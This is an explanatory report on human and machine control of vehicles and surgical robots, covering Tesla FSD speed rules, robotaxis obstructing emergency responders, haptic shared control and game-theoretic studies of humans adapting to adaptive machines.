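The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) wants regulators to reject both functions but has not asked for a ban on FSD as a whole. In a statement that September, ETSC (2026) argued that the offset breaches UN and EU rules. Its case rests on UN Regulation 171, which governs driver-assistance systems. Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity* quotes the clause that bars a system from letting the driver set a default deviation that takes the maximum speed above the limit. ETSC objects to Contextual Max Speed on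 narrower grounds. It accepts that road layout and markings can help a car work out the limit, but rejects the use of other drivers' speeding for this purpose.

The Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the first regulator to approve FSD in Europe, had justified the offset on grounds of safety and traffic flow. It has since approved an update that lowers the maximum offset from 50 to 10 percent and resets it to zero each time the car starts. Other speed functions are now off by default, but the regulator didn't specify which ones, according to UA.News' *Tesla limits driver-assistance speeding in Europe*. The 10 percent cap is a safety limit, while the reset resembles the rule for intelligent speed assistance, which also returns to its normal setting at every start.

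| | Intelligent speed assistance | FSD in the United States | FSD in Europe after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who normally picks the speed | The driver | The machine, guided by a profile | The machine, guided by the limit it recognizes |
| What the driver can adjust | The speed itself, and whether the reminder is on | The choice among five profiles | An offset of up to 10% |
| Who answers for speeding | The driver | The driver | The driver |

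Under the new cap, a driver can request at most 33 km/h in a 30 km/h zone that the car recognizes correctly. If the car identifies the limit as 50 instead, the cap allows 55. The Brussels testers used neither of the disputed functions, so removing both would not have prevented the speeding they recorded.

### The European vote

FSD, which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, operates in 12 EU countries under the Dutch approval. Approval for the whole EU depends on a committee of national representatives, which had not voted as of early December 2026. The committee's agenda for December 15 lists the matter "with possible vote", and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) also describes a vote that day as possible.

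Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) calculates that the 12 countries have 28.6 percent of the population. Germany, which supports approval, would bring the total to 47.1 percent, and France would raise it to 62.4, so at least one more country would have to join them. Countries that accepted the Dutch decision at home don't have to vote for it in Brussels.

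Speed is one of the main obstacles. In June, a spokesperson for Sweden's transport administration expected the country to vote in favor only if Tesla removed the speeding function, according to Claims Journal (2026). It is unclear whether a 10 percent cap will satisfy Sweden. Accounts of France's position differ. Tesla Mag writes that the government has not publicly stated a position, while TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that France has refused to authorize the system as it stands. If the EU rejects the application, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months and the national approvals based on it would also end, according to the Danish road authority.

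### Should the driver always be able to override?

A human override was the remedy for the machine's mistakes in Brussels, but in Texas one came just before a fatal crash. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy drove off the end of a residential street at more than 70 mph and hit a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila, who was inside. The speed limit was 30 mph, and drivers had to turn right where the street ended.

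The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, released preliminary findings in July. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged FSD and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reports that this disabled the system. The NTSB says only that the driver "overrode" it, and does not say whether the software was still doing anything, such as steering, when the car failed to turn.

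Nobody has established why the driver pressed the pedal. He said he had turned on FSD while changing the music and then "passed out". The car's data show no braking in the final minutes. Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter, and Avila's family is suing him and Tesla. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

If his account is accurate, the car responded to his foot on the pedal rather than to any decision he made. The usual argument for letting a person overrule a machine is that the person may have information the machine lacks. An unconscious driver knows nothing about the road, and neither does one who mistakes the accelerator for the brake. In both cases, the machine may better predict what the driver would want.

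Still, a car that can refuse to accelerate will sometimes refuse a driver who needs to get away from a truck that is about to hit the car from behind. Suppose p is the chance that a full press of the pedal is unintended, M is the harm from obeying an unintended press, and G is the harm from refusing a genuine one. Refusing does less harm on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × G, or equivalently p > G / (G + M)

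If obeying by mistake is four times as harmful as refusing by mistake, the car should refuse when p is above 20 percent. Across all driving, p is surely far lower than that, because people press the pedal hard to merge and overtake. But when a car is already doing 60 on a 30 mph street that is about to end, it is much harder to think of a good reason to keep accelerating. This favors an override that refuses full acceleration only in extreme cases.

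Such a rule also requires the car to detect its location and the speed limit correctly. A threshold of twice the limit would tolerate some errors. The Texas car was going more than 2.3 times the limit, and a car that misread a 30 km/h zone as a 50 km/h zone would only intervene later than it should. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a car that misidentified a motorway as a 30 km/h street could prevent the driver from accelerating in fast traffic. The car should therefore probably intervene only when its camera and map agree.

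A car could instead check whether the driver is fit to control its speed. European Teslas already use a cabin camera to monitor the driver's attention. If the camera showed closed eyes or a slumped head while the accelerator was fully pressed, the car could cut the power and come to a controlled stop. An alert driver would still control the speed, although the camera can misjudge someone in sunglasses and would not detect that an alert driver had pressed the wrong pedal.

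The case for giving drivers an unconditional right to brake is much stronger than the case for an unconditional right to accelerate. Unnecessary braking may cause a rear-end collision, but a car that overrides the driver's braking may kill a person it hasn't detected. Other machines, including the insulin pumps discussed later, already limit what their users can make them do. Limiting a driver's control in this way would also affect who is responsible, because the car's maker would find it harder to argue that the driver alone chose the speed.

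## Driverless cars at fires, crashes and police scenes

When a driverless taxi blocks a street, no driver can override it, so a firefighter, paramedic or police officer (together called responders) may have to deal with it despite having more urgent work. Responders rarely have time to find out why the car stopped, and it may have stopped because its makers consider that the safe thing to do.

### Why the car stops

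Driverless cars need a fallback, which regulators call the minimal risk condition, for when their software fails or they meet situations they can't handle. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV, 2026) requires companies to certify that their cars can reach this condition if the system fails. A car may also pause briefly to wait for advice or for the road to clear, and from behind this looks much like a minimal risk condition stop.

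The definition mentions crashes but not delays. That is reasonable on an ordinary street, where a stopped car is unlikely to hurt its passenger and other drivers can usually get around it. The break-even rule for a pedestrian deciding whether to step out also applies to the car, which should stop if its chance of hitting someone is higher than the harm from the delay divided by the harm from a collision.

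If a collision again counts as a million seconds and the car stops for one minute with only its passenger waiting, it should stop whenever the chance of a collision is above 0.006 percent, or about 1 in 17,000. If an ambulance is stuck behind it and each second of the ambulance's delay counts as 100 ordinary seconds, the weighted delay rises from 60 seconds to 6,060, and the threshold rises to about 0.6 percent, or 1 in 165. At a real chance of 1 in 1,000, the car should therefore stop if only its passenger is waiting, but keep going if the ambulance is behind it. A car whose objective leaves out the ambulance will stop in both cases, even if it estimates the risk accurately.

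Moving is also more dangerous at emergency scenes, because they are full of people on foot who aren't watching traffic, so the car shouldn't simply be bolder. Often the best choice is to stop somewhere else. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to describe how a car will come to a controlled stop after a dangerous failure, including how it will leave the travel lanes "to the extent practicable". But a car can pull over in time for an ambulance only if it recognizes the ambulance early enough.

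### How a responder can reach the car

Driverless cars don't always respond to lights, sirens and gestures, which are the fastest way to communicate because they reach every driver at once. Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026) reports that responders told a city council committee the cars usually obey traffic signals but had several times disregarded an officer directing traffic. In November, a Waymo car tried to pass a police traffic break on a Bay Area freeway, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), says such a car can identify everything on the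 road but often "can't understand context".

A responder can also talk to someone at the company, by phone or through the car's speakers. California's rules distinguish between a remote driver, who steers and brakes in real time, and a remote assistant, who only gives the car information, advice or a new goal. An assistant may therefore agree with an officer that the car has to move but still depend on the car to work out how. Remote workers also make mistakes. In at least one case, a remote operator told a Waymo car to pass a stopped school bus, according to an Austin American-Statesman report quoted in Off the Kuff's *More robotaxi safety issues* (2026). US Senator Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA that companies' policies and qualifications for these workers vary widely.

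Getting in and driving the car away gives a responder the most control, but it takes that person away from the emergency. Morrison, the head of NHTSA, told TTNews (2026) that responders don't bring extra staff to an emergency scene. Some cars can't be driven this way. The robotaxi made by Amazon-owned Zoox, for example, has no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox says this is why it has engaged with responders and city officials on training.

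Officials can also close an area digitally, or geofence it, by sending the company a location. The company then tells its cars to leave or stay away. One message can reach an entire fleet, but someone has to find time to send it.

### The Austin shooting

At about 2 a.m. on March 1, 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured fifteen at a bar on West Sixth Street in downtown Austin. Police shot the gunman dead. A Waymo car was on its way to pick up a man and his group nearby, according to The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian*. The man said the car got stuck in the middle of the street.

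CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* describes a bystander's video of a Waymo car inching forward in front of an ambulance without clearing the way. An officer appears to speak to the company through the car's external speaker, then gets in and drives the car away. Waymo told CBS News that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way and that the officer assisted.

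If that is right, the car was blocking the street because it was halfway through a U-turn to leave. Waymo gave a similar explanation for the Dallas incident, saying that car was partway through a three-point turn. A car could avoid this by checking that it has room and time to finish before turning in front of an emergency vehicle, and pulling over to the curb if it doesn't.

Accounts of the delay differ. According to the Statesman's reconstruction, as many as five driverless vehicles froze near the scene, and one sat across the road for nearly a minute before an officer could get into the front seat. Austin police told the council committee that moving the car took a few minutes, and the man waiting for his ride estimated a couple of minutes. The figures may differ because the Statesman counted only until the officer got in, while the others may have counted until the street was clear.

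Robert Luckritz, who heads the local emergency medical service, said crews arrived within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the car had affected any patient's outcome. His judgment deserves weight because his service treated the patients and had no obvious reason to protect Waymo. But the 57 seconds presumably refer to the first crews, and the blocked ambulance may have come later. The same delay could do more harm if the blocked ambulance were the only one nearby.

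### A blackout and a fire engine

Waymo's cars have also shut down during a power outage in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Blackouts are hard for any system that relies on remote help, because many cars can need it at the same time. Hypothetically, if 200 cars request advice at once and 20 assistants need a minute for each, the last car gets its answer after ten minutes, instead of one minute on a normal day. A company can therefore answer promptly in everyday service and still fail in a disaster, when responders most need clear streets.

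In Austin on September 14, 2026, an empty Waymo car and a fire engine with its emergency lights flashing got into a slow standoff at a hotel driveway. A hotel guest, David Munoz, filmed it, according to a short item by AutoSpies (2026). It is unclear how long the engine waited or whether the delay mattered to anyone. The car did not simply get out of the way, even though a fire engine with flashing lights is about as clear a signal as responders can give.

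### What Austin's figures leave out

The city of Austin keeps a database of incidents involving driverless vehicles. The Statesman found that robotaxis blocked traffic or ignored police directions in 25 percent of the incidents reported from July 2023 to June 2026. This percentage doesn't measure how often a car that meets an ambulance or a police officer gets in the way.

Suppose the database held 400 incidents, 100 of them of this kind and all 100 at emergency scenes. If the cars had encountered 200 emergency scenes in that time, they would have failed at half of them. If they had encountered 20,000, they would have failed at one in 200. These incidents would make up 25 percent of the reports in both cases. That share could even rise while the cars improved. If the companies had prevented 150 of the other 300 incidents, it would have risen to 40 percent, although the number of incidents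 at emergency scenes would still have been 100.

The category also combines a car stuck on a quiet side street with one that ignores an officer at a crash. People may report an empty robotaxi more readily than a human driver who is slow to pull over, and a fair comparison would also need the rate for human drivers. The Statesman's crash counts are hard to compare too. Since June 2025, Waymo has had 113 crashes in Austin, Avride 24, Tesla 20 and Zoox two, but Waymo's fleet is much larger than the others. Waymo's low crash rate per mile also leaves out incidents in which a car stops in front of an ambulance without crashing.

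California has started to collect some of the missing data. Companies there have to report the miles they drive and their "vehicle immobilizations", which are stops in a travel lane that end only when someone retrieves the car or a human drives it. This will give a rate of immobilizations per mile, but it won't include a car that blocks a street for two minutes and then drives off by itself. To calculate a rate per emergency, companies would also have to count how often their cars come near an emergency vehicle with its lights on, which they could probably do from their own recordings.

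### The federal letter

On July 8, 2026, Morrison wrote to the developers of driverless systems without naming any of them. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) reported a "clear pattern" of interference with responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

Morrison also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are "edge cases", the industry's term for rare or extreme situations. A company with limited engineering time can defend postponing work on rare situations, but that is harder to defend for emergencies, which happen every day in any large city.

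The letter asked developers to put their resources into the problem immediately, promised meetings by the end of the month and warned of enforcement. It did not set a test the cars must pass or a deadline for passing it. NHTSA has separately begun work on national performance standards for driverless cars and on its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017. The companies' proposals at the July meetings do not appear to be public.

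### California's rules

In April 2026, California's DMV adopted more specific rules, which require a response within 30 seconds in two situations (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Both requirements took effect on July 1. Staff must answer a dedicated emergency phone line within 30 seconds, and a responder standing near the car must be able to reach them through a voice link within the same time. Staff must also be able to immobilize the car, let the responder move it, or make it move as directed.

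The 30-second limit applies only to answering the call. These rules set no time limit for clearing the road, so a company could answer immediately and then spend three minutes asking for a badge number, much as happened in Dallas. The penalties that begin in 2028 for blocking responders for more than 30 seconds would close this gap.

The geofencing rules are weaker than the California DMV's announcement suggests. The announcement says any car inside a closed area must exit, but the adopted text only requires a company, within two minutes of receiving a geofencing message, to "issue direction" to its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department changed the wording after stakeholders objected that its draft went beyond the underlying statute. The statute, reproduced by FindLaw, does use the weaker wording. A company can therefore meet the two-minute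 duty even if one of its cars stays where it is, and a car that has frozen is the least likely to follow the direction. The DMV says a company could lose its permit if its cars violate a closure.

Two minutes is also too long at the start of an emergency. In Austin, crews arrived in less than half that time. Geofencing should be more useful at a fire that burns for hours, where the aim is to keep more cars away.

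Police in California can now also send a company a notice when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, doubts that small fines would matter much to a large company. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*, he says keeping count of violations might be enough to motivate one, but the important thing is what happens afterward.

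### Texas and the companies' replies

Texas passed its statewide law, Senate Bill 2807, in 2025. Companies need a state authorization and must file a plan explaining how responders should deal with their cars, according to TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026). The department's list of what companies must certify doesn't include a response time. Authorizations are free and don't expire, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

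TxDMV opened a public complaint process in June 2026, shortly after enforcement began, and announced it in *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). The Dallas Express reports that the department reviews cars that operate in ways that could cause death or serious injury and is unlikely to act on less dangerous behavior. It isn't clear whether blocking an ambulance meets that standard if the delay doesn't change any patient's outcome. Austin can't set a stricter standard, because Texas cities have little power over driverless cars.

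Plans for responders are useful but limited. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes Waymo in a list of companies with plans dated February 27, 2026, two days before the Austin shooting. A spokesperson for the emergency medical service said the officer who moved the car had followed established protocol. The preparation may well have shortened the delay, but it did not stop the car from blocking the street.

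Waymo did not attend the Austin council committee's meeting on the subject, but said in a written reply that it takes responsibility and learns from what happens. It had given city and state officials a detailed account of the shooting response and promised to improve its emergency procedures. But the account is confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the improvements address the cause, and other companies can't learn from it.

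Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports, quoted in Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026), wants cars that can't handle lights and sirens taken off the road until their makers prove they can. This would give companies a strong incentive to fix the problem. But if their cars crash less often than human drivers do, it would also put some passengers back into more dangerous cars in the meantime.

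### A phone line or a new objective

Most of these measures leave the car's own decisions alone:

| Measure | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Phone line and voice link | How quickly a responder can reach the company |
| Plans and training | What responders know about the car |
| Manual takeover | Who controls the car |
| Geofencing | Where the car may go, once the company passes on the order |
| Traffic notices and penalties | What it costs the company if the car misbehaves |

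Being able to talk helped people and robots cooperate in the block game, where both sides stood to earn more. On the street, a voice link helps most when the car lacks information. An officer can tell the remote staff about a fire around the corner that the car may not have recognized. But calling takes up the responder's time and helps only one car at a time. An officer facing five frozen cars could spend two and a half minutes waiting for someone to answer, even if every call met California's standard.

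Geofencing goes further because it puts a new safety limit on the car. Penalties may also change the objective if they are large enough to make a company train its cars differently. A penalty for blocking responders too long has the advantage of targeting the outcome, so the company can choose whether to improve how its cars recognize sirens, how they decide where to stop, or how its remote staff perform.

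A company could change the car's objective directly by penalizing delays to emergency vehicles, as in the calculation above, and letting the car break minor traffic rules to get out of the way. California already allows driverless cars to depart from the traffic code when necessary to improve the safety of their occupants or other road users, which arguably covers crossing a solid line to let an ambulance through. But even a very large penalty for delaying an ambulance won't affect a car that doesn't recognize one, and the failures in NHTSA's letter suggest that many cars need better recognition first.

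### Since July

Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. It returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, California. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass a police traffic break.

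On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to reconcile with its June recall report, which listed more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, or with the DMV's statement that the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action.

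The DMV imposed the ban mainly to protect construction workers, but to have it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to emergency vehicles as well as construction zones. This condition applies to the car's own driving, whereas the 30-second rule applies to the people who answer its calls. However, the ban covers only freeways, and the cars in Austin and Dallas blocked responders on city streets, where Waymo's service continues.

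## A person and a machine holding the same wheel or surgical tool

In haptic (touch-based) shared control, a person and a machine apply force to the same steering wheel, joystick or tool at the same time, and it moves according to their combined force. Each can sense almost immediately what the other is trying to do, whereas a firefighter who wants a driverless car to move has to wave, phone or climb in. A driver who drifts toward the edge of the lane feels the wheel pull back, and the car's sensors measure how hard the driver resists.

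*Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) traces persistent trouble with automation to misunderstandings between person and machine, in either direction. It notes that design guidelines commonly call for the two to interact continuously, with the person keeping final authority. A shared control provides that interaction, but how much authority the person keeps depends on how much force the machine applies.

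### A spring between two paths

The simplest kind of guidance acts like a spring attached to the machine's preferred path:

guiding force = stiffness × (machine's target − actual position)

Varga, Fritz and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation*, used a stiffness of 80 newtons per meter in a simulated surgical task, with some damping to prevent vibration. Suppose a surgeon wants the tool to pass 10 mm to the left of the machine's path, perhaps to avoid a blood vessel that is missing from the machine's plan. The machine pulls back with 80 × 0.01 = 0.8 newtons, about the weight of an 80-gram object, and the surgeon must push equally hard to keep the tool there. If the surgeon relaxes, the tool slides back, because the pull does not weaken however long or deliberately the surgeon has been pushing.

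A hand is springy too. If the surgeon pulls toward the preferred path with a stiffness of 80 newtons per meter, the tool settles between the two paths, closer to the side with the higher stiffness:

| Machine's stiffness | Force needed to hold the surgeon's path | Where the tool settles, measured from the machine's path |
|---|---|---|
| 40 N/m | 0.4 N | 6.7 mm |
| 80 N/m | 0.8 N | 5 mm |
| 240 N/m | 2.4 N | 2.5 mm |

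High stiffness helps if the machine's path is right and the surgeon's hand is unsteady, but it makes the surgeon's correction more tiring and less complete if the surgeon is right about the vessel.

A compromise between two paths can also be worse than either. *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) distinguishes conflicts over which maneuver to make from conflicts over the exact path. If driver and machine are both steering to overtake but at slightly different distances, the average is usually fine. If one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average leads straight into it. In a simulation in *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm* (2020), a driver and a machine with different goals canceled out each other's steering, and the wheel stayed almost straight.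 The conflict was much smaller when the machine lowered its stiffness.

Designers can also cap the force the machine applies. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) describes a simulator whose guidance never exceeded 5 newton-meters, so that the driver could always overpower it. A cap preserves the driver's final authority, but the driver still has to notice the problem and override the guidance in time.

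### What stiffer guidance gains and costs

Inui and Ryu (2025), in *SoftNash*, compared stiff and soft guidance by having 12 people follow a moving point with a pen-like device for 60 seconds at a time. Their softer guidance chose its force to minimize a cost that, in simplified form, is

a × (tracking error)² + b × (robot's force)² + τ × (robot's force − c × person's command)²

The last term penalizes the robot for departing from what the person is doing. A larger τ makes the robot push less and go along with the person more.

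| Guidance | Tracking error | Energy spent opposing the person | Sense of control (1–7) | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 15 mm | 0 | 6.4 | 65 |
| Conventional stiff guidance | about 9 mm | 0.053 J | 2.1 | 44 |
| Softened, τ = 2 | about 9 mm | 0.012 J | 5.4 | 27 |
| Very soft, τ = 8 | about 14 mm | at most 0.014 J | 6.2 | 58 |

Moderate softening did not measurably reduce accuracy, and people felt much more in control and found the task easier. With very soft guidance, most of the benefit disappeared. A designer who looks only at tracking error would therefore see no reason to choose moderate softening, even though users would prefer it.

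However, the person and the robot were both trying to follow the same point. The result shows that stiff guidance can be unpleasant even when they agree on the goal, but not what happens when they disagree. The energy measure is also incomplete, because it counts only force directed against the tool's movement. The surgeon who holds a tool 10 mm to the side while moving it forward pushes at right angles to the movement, so the measure would show no conflict even if the surgeon's hand became tired.

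Varga and colleagues tested guidance on 20 people who used a simulated da Vinci surgical robot to move a ring along a bent wire while trying not to touch it. Spring-like guidance reduced the average number of contacts from 31.9 to 20.9 and the time from 96 to 75 seconds. A more elaborate version, which was gentler near the wire and stiffer farther away but had the same maximum force, gave smaller improvements that were not statistically significant.

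Here people tended to feel more in control with guidance than without it, the opposite of Inui and Ryu's result, although this difference wasn't significant either. Perhaps guidance feels like help when people are struggling to do what they intend, and like interference when they are managing well enough. The task wasn't surgery, and because the participants had only a flat screen, without the depth that surgeons see, the guidance may have helped them more than it would help a surgeon.

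On the road, shared control seems to help mainly by keeping the driver's hands engaged. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared shared control with traded control, in which the machine steers alone until the driver applies enough force to take over completely. In the study, 24 people overtook traffic in a driving simulator. In every automated trial, the car steered toward a motorcycle without warning, as if it had failed to detect it.

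With shared control, drivers reacted sooner, used less peak force and kept a longer minimum time to collision. The researchers detected the driver's reaction somewhat differently in the two modes, which may explain part of the difference in reaction time. Results also favored shared control in an older experiment by Mulder and Abbink, summarized in *Buzz Buzz* (2026). With 1.4 seconds to contact, drivers hit the obstacle in 15.2 percent of cases with shared control and 21.2 percent when steering alone.

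George and colleagues also found that the more driver and machine pushed against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood their intentions. But the car was following a recorded path in both modes, so it couldn't have understood them. A driver may feel understood simply because the car's path happens to suit them, or because the car pushes too gently for them to notice when its path differs from theirs.

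### Changing the target

Lower stiffness makes it easier to push against a machine, but the conflict continues. Alternatively, the machine can change its target. Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving*, tested this approach with five drivers in a real car at 60 km/h. The car was programmed to stay in its lane, and the driver wanted to change lanes. When the car's target was fixed, the driver had to keep pushing for as long as the car was in the other lane. When the target could change, a large and persistent push made the car adopt the new lane. The opposing force then faded, and drivers needed much less effort overall.

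Nakade and colleagues contrast this with ordinary lane-centering systems, which use low stiffness so that drivers can steer against them. The low stiffness also makes these systems poor at following curves. They switch off when the driver pushes beyond a set threshold, then resume with the same preference as before when the driver eases off.

A machine can also adjust its stiffness to the person. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) reports a simulator experiment with 18 people in which the guidance responded to muscle activity in the driver's forearm. Drivers had a lower workload and less risk of leaving the lane than with fixed guidance or manual driving. In *Haptic guidance on demand*, Smisek, Mugge and colleagues let the strength of a person's grip control the strength of the guidance, partly to give the person an intuitive way to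 override the machine if it malfunctions.

All these methods treat a push or a tense muscle as evidence of what the person wants. It usually is, but someone who has passed out or made a mistake can also apply force, as with the accelerator in the Texas crash. A car that changes its target to match any sustained push on the wheel could let an unconscious driver steer it into another lane.

### Boundaries that do not give way

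Surgical robots can use a different rule, which researchers call a forbidden region. The surgeon moves the tool freely inside an approved area, and the robot prevents it from leaving. A bone-cutting robot, for example, can stop its saw at the edge of the planned cut. Unlike a guiding spring, the robot doesn't push the tool toward a particular path inside the area, so the surgeon can choose any path without resistance.

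If the robot enforces the edge with a spring, the tool can cross it by a distance equal to the surgeon's push divided by the spring's stiffness. A push of 10 newtons would carry the tool 12.5 cm past an edge with a stiffness of 80 newtons per meter, but only 1 mm past one with a stiffness of 10,000. A hard boundary therefore requires a very stiff and powerful robot, or one that cuts power to the saw.

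The two rules can work together. *Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation* (2026) describes a system for steering tiny magnetic robots through vessels. The operator feels a spring-like pull toward the planned path and a repulsive force near the vessel walls. At a distance d from the wall, the repulsive force is

k × (1/d − 1/d₀) × 1/d²

if d is less than a threshold d₀, and zero otherwise. When the robot moves from half the threshold distance to a quarter of it, the force becomes 12 times as strong. The pull toward the path fades as the machine takes over more of the steering, but the repulsion does not.

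A hard boundary makes most sense when crossing it would do serious harm and the robot can locate it precisely. The surgeon may have approved the boundary before the operation, in which case the robot is enforcing the surgeon's earlier decision. But if the patient's bone has shifted or the scan was inaccurate, the boundary may block a necessary cut or allow a dangerous one. Varga and colleagues note that differences in anatomy limit how accurate guidance can be. A surgeon who sees the error can push through soft guidance, but needs another option when the boundary is hard, such as stopping to correct the plan or finishing by hand.

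### Guidance learned with a simulated partner

Researchers can have a robot learn when and how hard to push instead of writing a force law, but the robot then needs a partner to practice with. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (Zhang, Handwerker and Varga, 2026) compares two such partners on a simulated task of moving a tool together around an obstacle. One partner was a fixed spring that pulled the tool along the planned path. The other was a second program that learned alongside the robot.

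They also compared ways of teaching safety. Two learning algorithms, MADDPG and rMAPPO, treated coming too close to the obstacle as a penalty, which the robot could trade against progress. A third method treated safety as a separate constraint that the robot had to satisfy while it learned. Afterward, the researchers froze what the robots had learned and paired them with two real operators, who completed ten attempts with each version between them:

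| Safety method | Training partner | Attempts completed | Time the two forces opposed each other | Force that canceled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty (MADDPG) | Fixed spring | 100% | 59% | 31% |
| Penalty (MADDPG) | Learning program | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| Penalty (rMAPPO) | Fixed spring | 100% | 69% | 42% |
| Penalty (rMAPPO) | Learning program | 70% | nearly 100% | 86% |
| Constraint | Fixed spring | 100% | 26% | 18% |
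| Constraint | Learning program | 100% | 94% | 54% |

Robots trained with a crude spring worked better with people than robots trained with an adaptive partner, probably because two programs that learn together can develop behaviors that work only with each other. In the simulation example shown, the constraint-trained robot and its learning partner coordinated their forces fairly well. With a real operator, the robot's and operator's forces opposed each other 94 percent of the time.

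The constraint-trained robots never hit the obstacle with a real operator. Some of the others did, including both penalty-trained robots that had practiced with the spring, whose tools overlapped the obstacle about 2 percent of the time. But in simulations with a more complicated obstacle, the constraint-trained robot strayed about 26 mm from the planned path, compared with 8 mm for rMAPPO, which collided with the obstacle. And because the constraint only shapes learning, nothing physically prevents the finished robot from violating it.

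The study had only two operators, so its results can't show how surgeons in general would perform. The researchers also calibrated the device with the same two people, and calculated the operators' forces from the device's movement instead of measuring them. Still, the results are a good reason to test learned guidance with people before trusting its performance with a simulated partner.

### When the person and the machine both adapt

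People also adapt to the machine, and the pair may settle into a stable pattern that goes against the preferences of one or both. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, turned the Prisoner's Dilemma and a rope-pulling game into movement tasks. Pairs of people mostly settled at Nash equilibria, while individuals playing both sides, one with each hand, found cooperative solutions.

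Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied what happens when one side is a machine. They ran three online experiments with 20 people each. The participant moved a cursor to choose a number h while the machine chose a number m, which the participant could not see. A bar on the screen showed the participant's cost, and the task was to keep it as small as possible. The costs were

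person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

The person would do best at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine at h = 0 and m = 0. Where they end up depends on how the machine adapts:

| Machine's method | Predicted h and m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its action fixed at −0.2 | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Adjusts its action immediately | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
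| Estimates how the person reacts, then plays its best reply | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Adjusts its rule for responding | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine repeatedly changed m in the direction that lowered its own cost. At the slowest setting, it didn't adapt, and m stayed at −0.2, the machine's part of the Nash equilibrium. The person's best reply is also −0.2. At the fastest setting, the machine always made m equal to h. Replacing m with h in the person's cost gives 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2. The person now leads, because moving the cursor also changes m. This nearly halves the person's cost without raising the machine's.

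In the second experiment, the machine made small changes to its behavior to learn how the person reacted. Both the person's and the machine's response rules moved toward the predicted equilibrium, which favored the person at the machine's expense. However, the shift in their actions was not statistically significant.

The method in the third experiment favored the machine. The machine followed a rule of the form m = L × h, tried two slightly different values of L, and moved toward the one that gave it a lower cost. If L is 5/11, the terms in the person's cost that would reward moving away from zero cancel out. The person's best choice is then h = 0, which makes m = 0 as well, and this is the machine's optimum. Participants were still making good choices, but the machine had changed what those choices led to, so they moved toward this point. The machine's final costs were not significantly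 different from its optimum.

This left the person worse off than when they lead, with a cost of 0.096 instead of 0.080, but better off than at the Nash equilibrium, where their cost is 0.144. The machine's method therefore improved on the Nash outcome for both sides while fully meeting the machine's objective.

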